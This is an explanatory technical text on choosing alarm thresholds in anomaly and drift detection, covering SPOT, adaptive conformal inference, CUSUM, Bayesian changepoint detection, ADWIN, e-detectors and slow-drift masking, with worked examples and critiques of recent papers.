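The threshold depends heavily on the shape $\xi$. It would be 10.5 with $\xi = 0.3$, and it falls to 6.6 as $\xi$ approaches zero. The data here include only 200 excesses for estimating $\xi$, and the uncertainty in the threshold grows as $q$ gets smaller.

After the initial sample, SPOT handles each new score in one of three ways. A score above $z_q$ raises an alarm and stays out of the fit, which prevents masking. A score between $t$ and $z_q$ joins the excesses, and SPOT refits the curve. A score below $t$ only increases the count $n$. Since SPOT never drops old excesses, the threshold moves less and less as the data accumulate.

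DSPOT, the version for drifting data, subtracts the average of the most recent normal values from each new value and applies SPOT to the difference. This handles a changing level, but if the spread changes, the threshold doesn't fully adjust until new excesses outweigh the old ones.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction sets the threshold at a percentile of reference scores. For a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds the 99th percentile. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it requires new normal scores and reference scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift breaks that condition.

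Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the percentile after every observation:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, and $\alpha_t$ is the rate used at time $t$, when the threshold is the $(1 - \alpha_t)$ quantile of the reference scores. $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the observation's score exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Each alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ and so raises the threshold, and each observation without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly.

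The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After $T$ observations,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, so no alarm can occur and $\alpha_t$ rises. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, every observation raises an alarm and $\alpha_t$ falls. The numerator on the right therefore stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the long-run alarm rate approaches $\alpha$ for any data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream.

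The guarantee doesn't cover any particular day. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.005$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.01$. Every alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00495, while an hour without one raises it by 0.00005. Three alarms in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.01 to −0.00485, and it then takes 97 hours without an alarm to return to zero. If the database fails during those four days, there will be no alarm, whatever the score.

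A larger step makes this worse. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a single alarm makes the threshold infinite for 79 hours. A smaller step shortens or prevents these gaps, but the threshold then takes longer to adapt after a real change in the data. The long-run rate also doesn't measure whether the alarms come at the right times, since a program that ignored the data and raised an alarm every hundredth hour would meet the same target.

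### Why a constant alarm rate is the wrong target

Gibbs and Candès designed their method for prediction intervals, where an observation outside the interval counts as a miss. In anomaly detection, an observation above the threshold may be exactly what the operator wants to find. The update can't distinguish false alarms from correct ones, so it holds their total constant:

$$\text{alarm rate} = \pi_A \times \text{detection rate} + \pi_N \times \text{false alarm rate}$$

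where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_N$ are the shares of anomalous and normal observations. At an alarm rate of 1 per cent, a 30-day month of hourly scores produces about seven alarms. In a month without faults, all seven are false. In a month with 36 faulty hours there are still only seven, so the detector misses at least 29 of those hours. A rolling 99th percentile has the same defect once its window fills with scores from the bad period.

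Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Every Ripple*, write down what a threshold $\theta$ should minimise instead, which is the expected cost of errors:

$$\pi_N C_{fp}\int_\theta^\infty p_N(a)\,da + \pi_A C_{fn}\int_{-\infty}^\theta p_A(a)\,da$$

$C_{fp}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $C_{fn}$ is the cost of a missed anomaly, and $p_N$ and $p_A$ are the distributions of normal and anomalous scores. At the minimum,

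$$\frac{p_A(\theta)}{p_N(\theta)} = \frac{\pi_N C_{fp}}{\pi_A C_{fn}}$$

When anomalies become more common, the right-hand side gets smaller. If higher scores are stronger evidence of an anomaly, the best threshold must then go down.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 and faulty ones a bell curve centered on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a missed fault is as bad as 100 false alarms.

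| Share of faulty hours | Threshold with the lowest cost | Threshold that keeps alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.8 |

The two thresholds are close while faults are rare. When faults become common, the constant-rate rule raises the threshold to 4.8, which catches a fifth of them. The lowest-cost threshold falls to 1.6, which would catch 99 per cent. A constant alarm rate makes sense if the technicians can investigate only seven alarms a month, but it is a poor choice if the aim is to find the faults.

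### What DyMETER adds

DyMETER, the detector by Zhu and colleagues, sets a preliminary threshold $\theta_0$ at a high percentile of the latest 64 scores that it classified as normal. Taken literally, their formula with their setting of 0.95 would put the threshold at the 5th percentile, but they presumably mean the 95th. Like SPOT, DyMETER leaves out the scores it flagged. Zhu and colleagues don't minimise the full cost, because anomalies are too rare for DyMETER to estimate $p_A$.

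The new element is a correction for uncertain cases. A second window collects scores close to $\theta_0$ on inputs that a separate network identifies as unfamiliar. "Close" means within one median absolute deviation of the normal scores. If $\hat{a}$ is the median of the scores in this second window, the final threshold is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + 0.8\,(\theta_0 - \hat{a})$$

With $\theta_0 = 4.0$ and $\hat{a} = 3.5$, the threshold rises to 4.4. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies, although Zhu and colleagues present the rise as protection against missed anomalies. When the network signals concept drift, DyMETER also discards both windows and starts again, which can stop the endless alarms that exclusion can cause.

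A window of accepted scores is biased low because the highest normal scores never enter it. Suppose a threshold at the 95th percentile accepts 95 per cent of normal scores. Once the window has refilled with accepted scores, its 95th percentile accepts only 95 per cent of those, or about 90 per cent of all normal scores. After ten refills, the threshold accepts only 57 per cent. DyMETER's correction and resets may counteract this, but the published results don't show whether they do.

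Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on 23 datasets and reported better results with the correction than with the plain percentile, such as an AUROC of 0.906 instead of 0.864 on logs from a supercomputer. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the result is weak evidence that the final alarms were better. The false alarm rate and the share of anomalies caught at the threshold DyMETER used would be more informative.

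### Can a moving threshold beat every fixed one?

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, claim a proof that it can. They study drift detectors, which monitor a classifier's errors and trigger retraining when a statistic crosses a threshold. Their measure of success is the classifier's accuracy $A$ over the whole stream, and their theorem is

$$\max_{\text{moving thresholds}} A \;\ge\; \max_{\text{fixed thresholds}} A$$

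The proof divides the stream into segments with one drift each and finds the most accurate fixed threshold for each segment. A moving threshold can switch to the best value at the start of each segment, and no single fixed threshold can be more accurate than that.

The inequality is true but close to trivial, since a moving threshold can keep the same value in every segment and so match any fixed one. Lu and colleagues add that the moving threshold is strictly better whenever the chosen values differ between segments. That doesn't quite follow, because several thresholds may be equally good within a segment, and one value may be among the best in all of them.

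The larger problem is that the comparison relies on information a detector on live data doesn't have, namely where the segments begin and which threshold will turn out best. Suppose calm and busy weeks alternate. In calm weeks, normal scores reach 3 and faults score 5, and in busy weeks, normal scores reach 6 and faults score 8. A threshold of 4 in calm weeks and 7 in busy weeks separates faults from normal scores perfectly. But a detector that uses the previous week's best threshold will use 7 in every calm week and 4 in every busy one, so it will miss the faults in calm weeks and raise false alarms in busy ones. This is worse than either fixed threshold, because a fixed 4 would catch every fault and a fixed 7 would avoid every false alarm.

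Their practical algorithm, Dynamic Threshold Determination, uses a trial after each alarm instead of hindsight. It runs three versions of the classifier side by side, usually for a few batches of data. One version was retrained a batch before the alarm, one was retrained at the alarm, and one was not retrained. If the version retrained early is the most accurate, the algorithm lowers the threshold to the previous batch's statistic. If the version without retraining is the most accurate, it raises the threshold to just above the statistic that caused the alarm. Otherwise it leaves the threshold unchanged.

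The trial needs the correct answers for recent data, which many anomaly detectors never get. It also starts only after an alarm, so if the threshold is too high to trigger one, it will stay too high.

Lu and colleagues added the algorithm to a range of existing drift detectors, and accuracy rose in most comparisons. On flight-delay data, one detector's alarms fell from 36 to 3 while the classifier's accuracy rose from about 49 to 58 per cent. In one exception, on the same data but with a classifier that retrained only after alarms, accuracy was 55.6 per cent with another detector's fixed threshold and 52.2 per cent with the algorithm. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to short trials in which the wrong version wins by chance.

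These experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they used the fixed threshold recommended in each detector's original paper, which may not be the best one for the data. The fall from 36 alarms to 3 suggests that a higher fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same gain. Lu and colleagues did try three fixed thresholds for one detector, PUDD. With their simplest classifier, retrained only after alarms, the best of the three reached 54.4 per cent on the flight data, while the best adaptive run reached 53.2. On Australian electricity prices, the adaptive runs did clearly better, with 69.0 per cent against 62.8.

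## Adding up small surprises to detect a lasting change

The cracked bearing raised the sensor's average reading from 100 to 104. Individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 10, so the change is too small to stand out in any one of them. But the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 1, so an average of 104 is four standard deviations above the expected 100.

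Several mild surprises can be stronger evidence than one large one. A single reading of 130 is three standard deviations above normal, which happens by chance about once in 740 readings. A reading of 115 is unremarkable, since one normal reading in 15 is at least that high. But ten readings of 115 in a row are a combined 15 standard deviations above normal. The sum of ten normal readings has a standard deviation only √10, or about 3.2, times that of a single reading, so the total is 4.7 of its own standard deviations too high, which happens by chance about once in a million. This only works if the surprises are in the same direction, because the deviations of ten readings that alternate between 115 and 85 add up to zero.

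### CUSUM

An operator doesn't know in advance when a fault will start, so the detector can't simply average the readings since then. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, handles this with a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the signed, standardised forecast error, $k$ is a small allowance, and the alarm goes off when the total $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. In normal operation $z_t$ averages zero, so the allowance pulls the total down. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that a later fault would have to offset.

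Suppose the sensor normally averages 100, and a fault raises its readings from the fourth onwards. With the common settings $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the total changes as follows.

| Step | Reading | $z_t$ | $S_{t-1} + z_t - k$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 95 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 112 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 116 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
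| 6 | 104 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 119 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 114 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 109 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 121 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No reading comes close to 130, so a three-standard-deviation rule would not have raised an alarm. CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, the last time the total was zero. Here that is step 3, which is correct. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives an example where this date is six readings too early. The mean rises after the seventh reading, but the total was last at zero after the first.

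The allowance should be half the shift that the operator wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces this rule to a classical test that compares two hypotheses as data arrive. If a fault would raise the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations, the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is with the fault than without it is

$$\delta z_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

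With $k = \delta/2$, CUSUM therefore adds up log-probability ratios. At step 10, the readings since the sum was last zero are $e^{6.0}$, or about 400, times as probable with a shift of one standard deviation as without one.

The textbook chapter compares the two rules by the average number of readings before an alarm. Its CUSUM keeps a second running total to detect downward shifts.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ |
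|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast and has fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect very large shifts, so operators often run both rules together.

The bearing's shift of 0.4 is smaller than the allowance of 0.5, so the total still drifts downwards on average and crosses the limit only by chance. A standard approximation gives a wait of about 60 readings, compared with 200 for the three-standard-deviation rule. Setting the allowance $k$ to 0.2, and the limit $h$ to 9.8 to keep false alarms equally rare, reduces the wait to about 42 readings.

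CUSUM requires the normal mean and standard deviation, and small errors in them accumulate. If the sensor's true mean is 102 and the operator believes it is 100, the average time to a false alarm falls from 465 readings to about 190. The averages in the table also assume independent readings from a bell curve. Correlated readings can also cause more false alarms, since a run of high values may then be normal.

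An operator could instead add up surprisals after subtracting their usual average, but surprisal doesn't show whether a reading was too high or too low. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the readings raises the average surprisal by only 0.11 of surprisal's standard deviation, so an average of surprisals needs about 12 times as many readings as an average of the readings themselves to give equally strong evidence.

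### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM tests for a shift of a chosen size. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible time since the last change, which they call the run length. After each reading, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each run length, predict the new reading from the data in that run alone, and note the probability the prediction gave to the actual reading.
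2. Multiply each run length's old probability by this number.
3. Split the result in two. A share $H$, the prior chance of a change at each step, moves to run length zero, and the rest moves to a run one reading longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the sensor has been steady at 100 for a long time, and $H$ is 1/250. If the mean changes, its new value is drawn from a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 50. The readings then jump to 120 and stay there. The probability that the mean has changed is 0.5 per cent after the first reading of 120, 3 per cent after the second, and 17, 57, 90 and 98 per cent after the next four. Because changes are rare, a single reading of 120 is more likely to be noise than a change, but noise is unlikely to produce several such readings in a row.

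An alarm on the probability of run length zero would be useless, because with a constant $H$, step 3 sets that probability to exactly $H$ after every reading, whatever the data. Evidence of a change appears one step later, in the probabilities of short runs, so an operator could set the alarm on the total probability of runs shorter than, say, ten readings.

The method assumes that readings between two changes are independent draws from one distribution of a known family, and that the new parameters after each change don't depend on the old ones. It has trouble with data that don't fit these assumptions. A single electrical glitch that produces a reading of 160 immediately raises the probability of a change above 99.99 per cent, because the model allows for lasting changes but not glitches. When the next reading is 100 again, the most probable explanation under the model is a second change.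 Gradual drift doesn't fit the model either.

Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on measurements from a drilled well, share prices from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of mining disasters. In the well data, the inferred changes matched the visible jumps. On the plot of share prices, they marked three events, including the start of the oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. These are demonstrations, since Adams and MacKay didn't set an alarm rule or count false alarms. The calculation adapts easily to other data, and *BLAST* (2025) applies it to streams of images.

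### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà, needs neither a known mean nor a prior chance of change. It keeps a window of recent values, such as a classifier's errors (1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer), and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a margin, ADWIN reports a change and drops old data. Despite the usual description of the method as a comparison of two halves, the parts can have different lengths. In its simplest version, the margin for a window of $n$ values is

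$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm at each step.

With 500 values in each part and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.15. A rise in the error rate from 10 to 30 per cent would set off the alarm, but detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent would take about 1,200 values in each part. The margin is wide because it has to hold for independent values between 0 and 1 with any distribution. The guarantee also applies to each step separately, so it doesn't usefully limit the number of false alarms over a long stream.

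### Comparing a batch with reference data

Many monitoring systems collect a day's data and test whether the batch could have come from the same source as the reference data. Three common measures are:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks at one feature at a time. It finds the value at which the share of data below it differs most between the batch and the reference data. If 55 per cent of the customers in the reference data are under 40, but only 35 per cent of today's are, the gap is at least 0.20. For a batch of 50 and a large reference set, the 5 per cent threshold is about 0.19.
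- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles all features together. Given a formula for the similarity of two data points, it adds the average similarity within the batch to that within the reference data, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The detector finds the threshold by shuffling the two sets together and recalculating the score many times. The result depends on the similarity formula.
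- The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, divides a feature into bins. If $r_i$ and $b_i$ are the shares of the reference data and the batch in bin $i$, the index is $\sum_i (b_i - r_i)\ln(b_i/r_i)$. The usual threshold of 0.2 is a convention and doesn't correspond to any particular false alarm rate.

The KS and MMD thresholds assume independent data points. The KS threshold also assumes a continuous feature, and is conservative when the feature has many tied values.

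The influential 2019 paper *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, compared such methods on image data with artificial shifts. Running the statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best. The comparison measured how well a test detects a shift when run once, whereas a monitoring system runs its tests every day.

### Many tests, every day

A 5 per cent test raises a false alarm on one normal batch in 20. If a system tests 14 independent features a day, the chance of at least one false alarm is

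$$1 - 0.95^{14} = 0.51$$

That is about 15 false-alarm days a month. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at a level of 0.36 per cent. The chance of a false alarm on any given day falls to 4.9 per cent, but the chance of at least one in 30 days is still 78 per cent. Correcting for the days as well would make each test so strict that it would miss smaller changes.

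Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms under daily monitoring. The data were the Adult Income dataset, about 30,000 records with 14 features such as age. Singh drew a batch from the same data on each of 30 simulated days, so every alarm was false, and repeated the whole run with five random seeds. PSI raised alarms on the following numbers of days, on average:

| Batch size | Alarm days out of 30 |
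|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 and above | 0 |

Sampling noise explains the result for the smallest batches. With ten equal bins and a large reference set, the average PSI of a normal batch of $n$ records is about $9/n$. That is 0.18 at 50 records, just below the threshold, and 0.045 at 200. At 50 records, each feature has roughly a one-in-three chance of exceeding the threshold, so with 14 features an alarm is almost certain. At 100 records, the same calculation gives only about seven alarm days, so something else must have contributed to the 29, perhaps features with rare categories.

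Singh's results for the other detectors are harder to trust. Singh credits the Bonferroni correction with substantially reducing false alarms, but the appendix tables list identical counts with and without it for every test and batch size. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

The counts are too low. KS averaged at most 0.4 alarm days out of 30, whereas the calculation above gives 15 for independent features, and Singh doesn't explain how 14 feature tests became one daily alarm. The way the tests were combined can't explain the low MMD counts, because MMD is a single test of all the features. Over all batch sizes and seeds, MMD raised nine alarms in 1,500 simulated days, but a 5 per cent test should raise about 75. MMD also detected none of the artificial shifts in age, even the 20-year shift, for which KS raised an alarm on 90 per cent of days.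 The warning about PSI and small batches is credible because it follows from the formula, but the 200-record figure comes from one dataset and shouldn't serve as a general rule.

### Betting against the absence of change

Some newer methods can check for a change after every observation and still limit false alarms over the whole stream. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, the conformal test martingale, as a series of bets. The detector gives each observation a score and calculates $p$, the share of all scores so far that are lower, breaking ties at random. If the observations are exchangeable, as conformal prediction also requires, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

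The detector starts with a capital of 1 and bets that $p$ will not be evenly spread. One possible bet multiplies the capital by $1 + (p - 0.5)$, which is 1.4 for a $p$ of 0.9 and 0.6 for a $p$ of 0.1. The bet is fair because the multiplier averages 1 when nothing has changed. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. The detector can therefore raise an alarm at 100, however often the operator checks. If a fault pushes every $p$ to 0.9, the capital passes 100 at the 14th observation. In practice, Vovk and colleagues split the capital between bets on high values, bets on low values and no bet, because they don't know the direction of the change in advance.

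One test of the method used a program that predicts wine quality from chemical measurements. The program learned from white wines, and after 1,000 more white wines the stream switched to red. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 70 red wines when the score was the signed prediction error of one kind of model, and 222 when it was the absolute error. The fastest score, with a delay of 29, measured only how far a wine's chemistry was from that of the training wines. That score would also react to a shift that left the predictions accurate, which may not be a reason to retrain.

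The drawback is that a fair game with varying multipliers usually loses money slowly. With the simple bet above, the capital typically shrinks by about 4 per cent per observation while nothing changes. After 1,000 quiet observations, a fault that pushes every $p$ to 0.9 would take about 150 observations to set off the alarm instead of 14, and after 10,000 it would take more than 1,300. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay can grow in proportion to how late the change comes.

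### E-detectors

The remedy is to keep starting new bets, as CUSUM does when it returns to zero. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turn this into a general method. Imagine that a new gambler arrives before each observation with a capital of 1 and bets that a change has just begun. While nothing has changed, the game is fair or unfavourable, so after $t$ observations the gamblers' combined capital averages at most $t$. An e-detector is any non-negative score $M$ with this property, even if a rule based on the data decides when to stop:

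$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

where $\tau$ is the stopping time. If the alarm goes off when $M$ reaches 1,000, then $M_\tau$ is at least 1,000 at that moment, so the average time to a false alarm must also be at least 1,000.

If $L_t$ is the multiplier for the latest observation, the combined capital is easy to update:

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1)$$

For the sensor, $L_t$ can be the probability ratio behind CUSUM, $e^{z_t - 0.5}$. On the ten readings in the first table, $M$ then rises to 1,213, so an alarm set at 1,000 would go off at the tenth reading, as the CUSUM alarm did. Replacing $M_{t-1} + 1$ with the larger of $M_{t-1}$ and 1 gives the capital of the most successful gambler, which is CUSUM on a different scale. A CUSUM limit of 5 corresponds to a capital of $e^5$, or 148, which guarantees an average of at least 148 readings before a false alarm. The actual average is about 930 for the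 upward total alone.

Unlike classical CUSUM, the detector doesn't need the data to follow a bell curve or even be independent. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game. They assumed only that the difference never exceeds 80 points and that the team's average was −1 or worse before any improvement. The detector was guaranteed to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, and it raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. The user still has to describe the normal state and the change to look for. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove that requirement for many kinds of data. Their detector calculates the evidence against each unchanging distribution that the data might have come from, and raises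 an alarm only when even the best of these fits the data badly.

A detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm on the first observation half the time, and on the 2,000th otherwise, averages about 1,000 observations. An e-detector with a limit of 1,000 cannot behave this way, because its chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $m/1000$.

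An operator who can't tolerate even one false alarm can give later gamblers less starting capital. This limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, as with the single series of bets. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for independent data and late changes, no method can do fundamentally better. In their simulation of a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting the bets reduced the delay by a factor of up to about 350. The factor is that large because the change came very late, which is the worst case for the older method.

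Tests based on ranks have two further weaknesses that restarting doesn't remove. First, they require exchangeability, a strict condition that a web server's raw hourly counts violate every day because traffic varies with the time of day. The detector would have to use forecast errors with the daily cycle removed. Second, the detector adds each new observation to the data it uses to rank the next one. In some of the wine runs, the red wines gradually came to look normal and the capital stopped growing. With the least sensitive score, at least a quarter of the runs went through all 1,000 red wines without an alarm.

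## Updating the expectation, and the slow changes this hides

Like the wine detector, most long-running detectors learn from new observations, because traffic grows, sensors age and customers change their habits. But a detector that accepts harmless changes will eventually accept harmful ones too.

### Ways to forget

The simplest update is exponential forgetting:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + L\,(x_t - b_t)$$

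Here $b_t$ is the expectation, $x_t$ is the observation, and $L$ is the fraction of each error that is added to the expectation. With $L = 0.05$ and daily readings, an observation's weight falls by 5 per cent a day and halves in about two weeks.

A sliding window instead averages only the latest $n$ observations. With $n = 2/L - 1$, it lags behind a steady trend as much as exponential forgetting does and is equally noisy, so $L = 0.05$ corresponds to a 39-day window. The main difference is that an outlier fades gradually under exponential forgetting but drops out of a window all at once.

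*A survey of streaming data anomaly detection in network security* (Zhou, 2025) lists two more options. A landmark window keeps everything since a fixed starting point, and a tilted-time window keeps recent data in detail and older data in coarser summaries.

Models that take a lot of computation to update, such as neural networks, usually learn in larger steps. The operator retrains them on a schedule, or whenever a separate test detects a change in the data.

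### Short and long memory

Suppose the sensor from the earlier sections, whose noise has a standard deviation of 10, raises an alarm when a reading is more than 30 above the expectation. A technician then moves the sensor, which is harmless but permanently raises its readings by 60. The table shows how long the average error stays above the threshold after the move, and how much noise alone makes the expectation vary.

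| $L$ | Days of alarms after the harmless jump | Standard deviation of the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.7 |

A short memory ends the unnecessary alarms sooner, but it gives a noisier expectation and would absorb a lasting fault just as quickly.

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off for a variational autoencoder, which stores each input as a probability distribution. They retrained it on windows of 100 to 2,000 observations and then changed the data abruptly. The network with a window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the one with a window of 100, but ended up more accurate. The network with a window of 1,000 adapted considerably sooner than the one with 2,000, but was clearly less accurate in the end. Their full detector therefore combines ten networks with window lengths chosen at random between 1,000 and 3,000.

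The detector also retrains after a drift alarm. Ten tests compare recent reconstruction errors with those on a reference set. If all ten signal a change, the detector discards its networks and trains new ones on data saved since the first warning. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, performance fell to zero between the change and the alarm, then returned to roughly its old level after two more updates.

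A false drift alarm is harmful because the detector replaces a well-trained model with one trained on little data. When Li and colleagues used one test instead of ten, the detector raised one false alarm on each of two datasets, and performance dropped noticeably after both.

On an artificial dataset called Sea, adding the drift tests to continuous retraining cut the false alarm rate from 46 to 23 per cent and raised the share of anomalies found from 90 to 98 per cent. This is an extreme case, since the normal and anomalous regions swap places at each change. Some of the other results are doubtful. On forest data, Li and colleagues report that the share of anomalies found averaged 0.857 and the share of normal cases passed averaged 0.700. The geometric mean of the two rates can then average at most 0.77, but they report 0.82.

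*ADDAEIL* (2025) describes a less drastic response to drift. Its detector is an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees that separate unusual points from the rest in few steps. Two statistical tests compare consecutive windows of data, and the size of the difference determines how many trees to replace. The detector then replaces the trees whose behaviour has changed most and keeps the others. It checks the trees as well as the data because, according to the paper, distribution tests often trigger unnecessary updates by reacting to small changes that don't affect the model's performance.

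### How a steady rise stays hidden

A comparison of consecutive windows can miss a change that is slow enough, and so can a comparison with an updated expectation. Suppose the sensor's true level rises by $d$ at every step. If $e_t = x_t - b_t$ is the error and we leave out the noise, then

$$e_{t+1} = (x_t + d) - (b_t + L e_t) = (1 - L)\,e_t + d$$

The error stops growing when each update removes as much as the rise adds, so that $L e = d$, or

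$$e = \frac{d}{L}$$

With $L = 0.05$ and a rise of 0.25 a day, the average error settles at 5, half a standard deviation of the noise, however long the rise continues. It reaches 90 per cent of that value in 45 days. After a year the sensor's level has risen by 91, more than nine standard deviations, but the average error is still 5.

The rise adds few alarms. With the threshold at three standard deviations, a steady sensor raises a false alarm for a high reading about once every two years. The rising sensor raises about two alarms a year, and each looks like a stray high reading. The average error would reach the threshold of 30 only if the level rose by 1.5 a day, or nearly 550 a year.

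An alarm with a longer memory misses fewer slow changes. At $L = 0.01$, a steady rise of 18 a year produces an average error of 5, whereas at $L = 0.2$ the rise must be 365 a year to produce the same error. A model with a trend term, such as the Holt-Winters method, misses more slow changes because it also estimates the slope, so its average error on a steady rise shrinks to zero.

If the operator instead retrains the model every 90 days on the average of the latest 90 days, the same rise of 0.25 a day produces an error of about 11 just after retraining and 34 just before the next one. Alarms become frequent in the last two weeks of each period and mostly stop after retraining. The operator could easily mistake this drop in alarms for a repair.

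### Frozen and slow baselines

The errors stay small, but the expectation itself moves a long way. Since each update adds $L$ times the error, the sum of all the errors is

$$\sum_t e_t = \frac{b_{\text{end}} - b_{\text{start}}}{L}$$

A CUSUM of the errors can therefore detect some slow rises, but a slow enough rise produces errors smaller than the CUSUM's allowance. A more direct check is to measure how far the expectation has moved (the expectation drift) by comparing the expectation with a reference that moves less.

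One option is to compare recent readings with a frozen reference, such as a normal level of 100 that the operator knows from a long clean period. An average of the latest 30 readings has a standard error of 1.8. With the rise of 0.25 a day, this average is three standard errors above 100 after about 37 days.

The other option is to add a second expectation that updates more slowly. With $L = 0.005$, it eventually lags 50 behind the rising level, while the faster expectation lags 5 behind, so the gap between them approaches 45. Noise alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 1.4. The gap reaches three times that after about 37 days, so in this example the two checks are equally fast.

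The frozen reference and the slow expectation respond differently to a harmless permanent change. When the technician's move raises the readings by 60, the frozen reference keeps signaling a change until someone replaces it. The slow expectation catches up by itself, but the gap takes about a year and a half to return to normal. The slow expectation also misses rises below about 8 a year.

Li and colleagues' drift tests use a frozen reference of roughly the first 200 observations, which the detector replaces with incoming data after each drift alarm. Their most gradual artificial change took 1,000 observations, so the experiments are little evidence about changes that take months or years. Comparing consecutive windows, as *ADDAEIL* does, is worse than using a frozen reference for detecting slow changes. With week-long windows, the rising sensor's average differs by 1.75 from one week to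 the next, but the standard error of that difference is 5.3.

### Gaps and weights in disease surveillance

Health agencies face the same problem when they count cases, because an outbreak usually grows over days or weeks. Its early cases enter the baseline and raise the limit for later ones. This resembles the masking by a short burst described earlier, except that here the early cases mask later growth in the same outbreak.

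The C2 method in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the test day. It calculates the mean and standard deviation from the seven days before the gap and sets the alarm limit at the mean plus three standard deviations.

Suppose a clinic records 17, 22, 20, 25, 16, 21 and 19 cases in an ordinary week. An outbreak then produces 24 cases on its first day and 28 on its second, and the daily count keeps rising by four each day. The table starts on the third day of the outbreak.

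| Day of outbreak | Cases | Limit without a gap | Limit with a two-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 34.0 | 29.2 (alarm) |
| 4 | 36 | 39.9 | 30.2 (alarm) |
| 5 | 40 | 46.8 | 34.0 (alarm) |
| 6 | 44 | 52.1 | 39.9 (alarm) |
| 7 | 48 | 58.5 | 46.8 (alarm) |
| 8 | 52 | 61.9 | 52.1 |

The method never raises an alarm without the gap. With the gap, alarms begin on the third day but stop on the eighth, while the outbreak is still growing.

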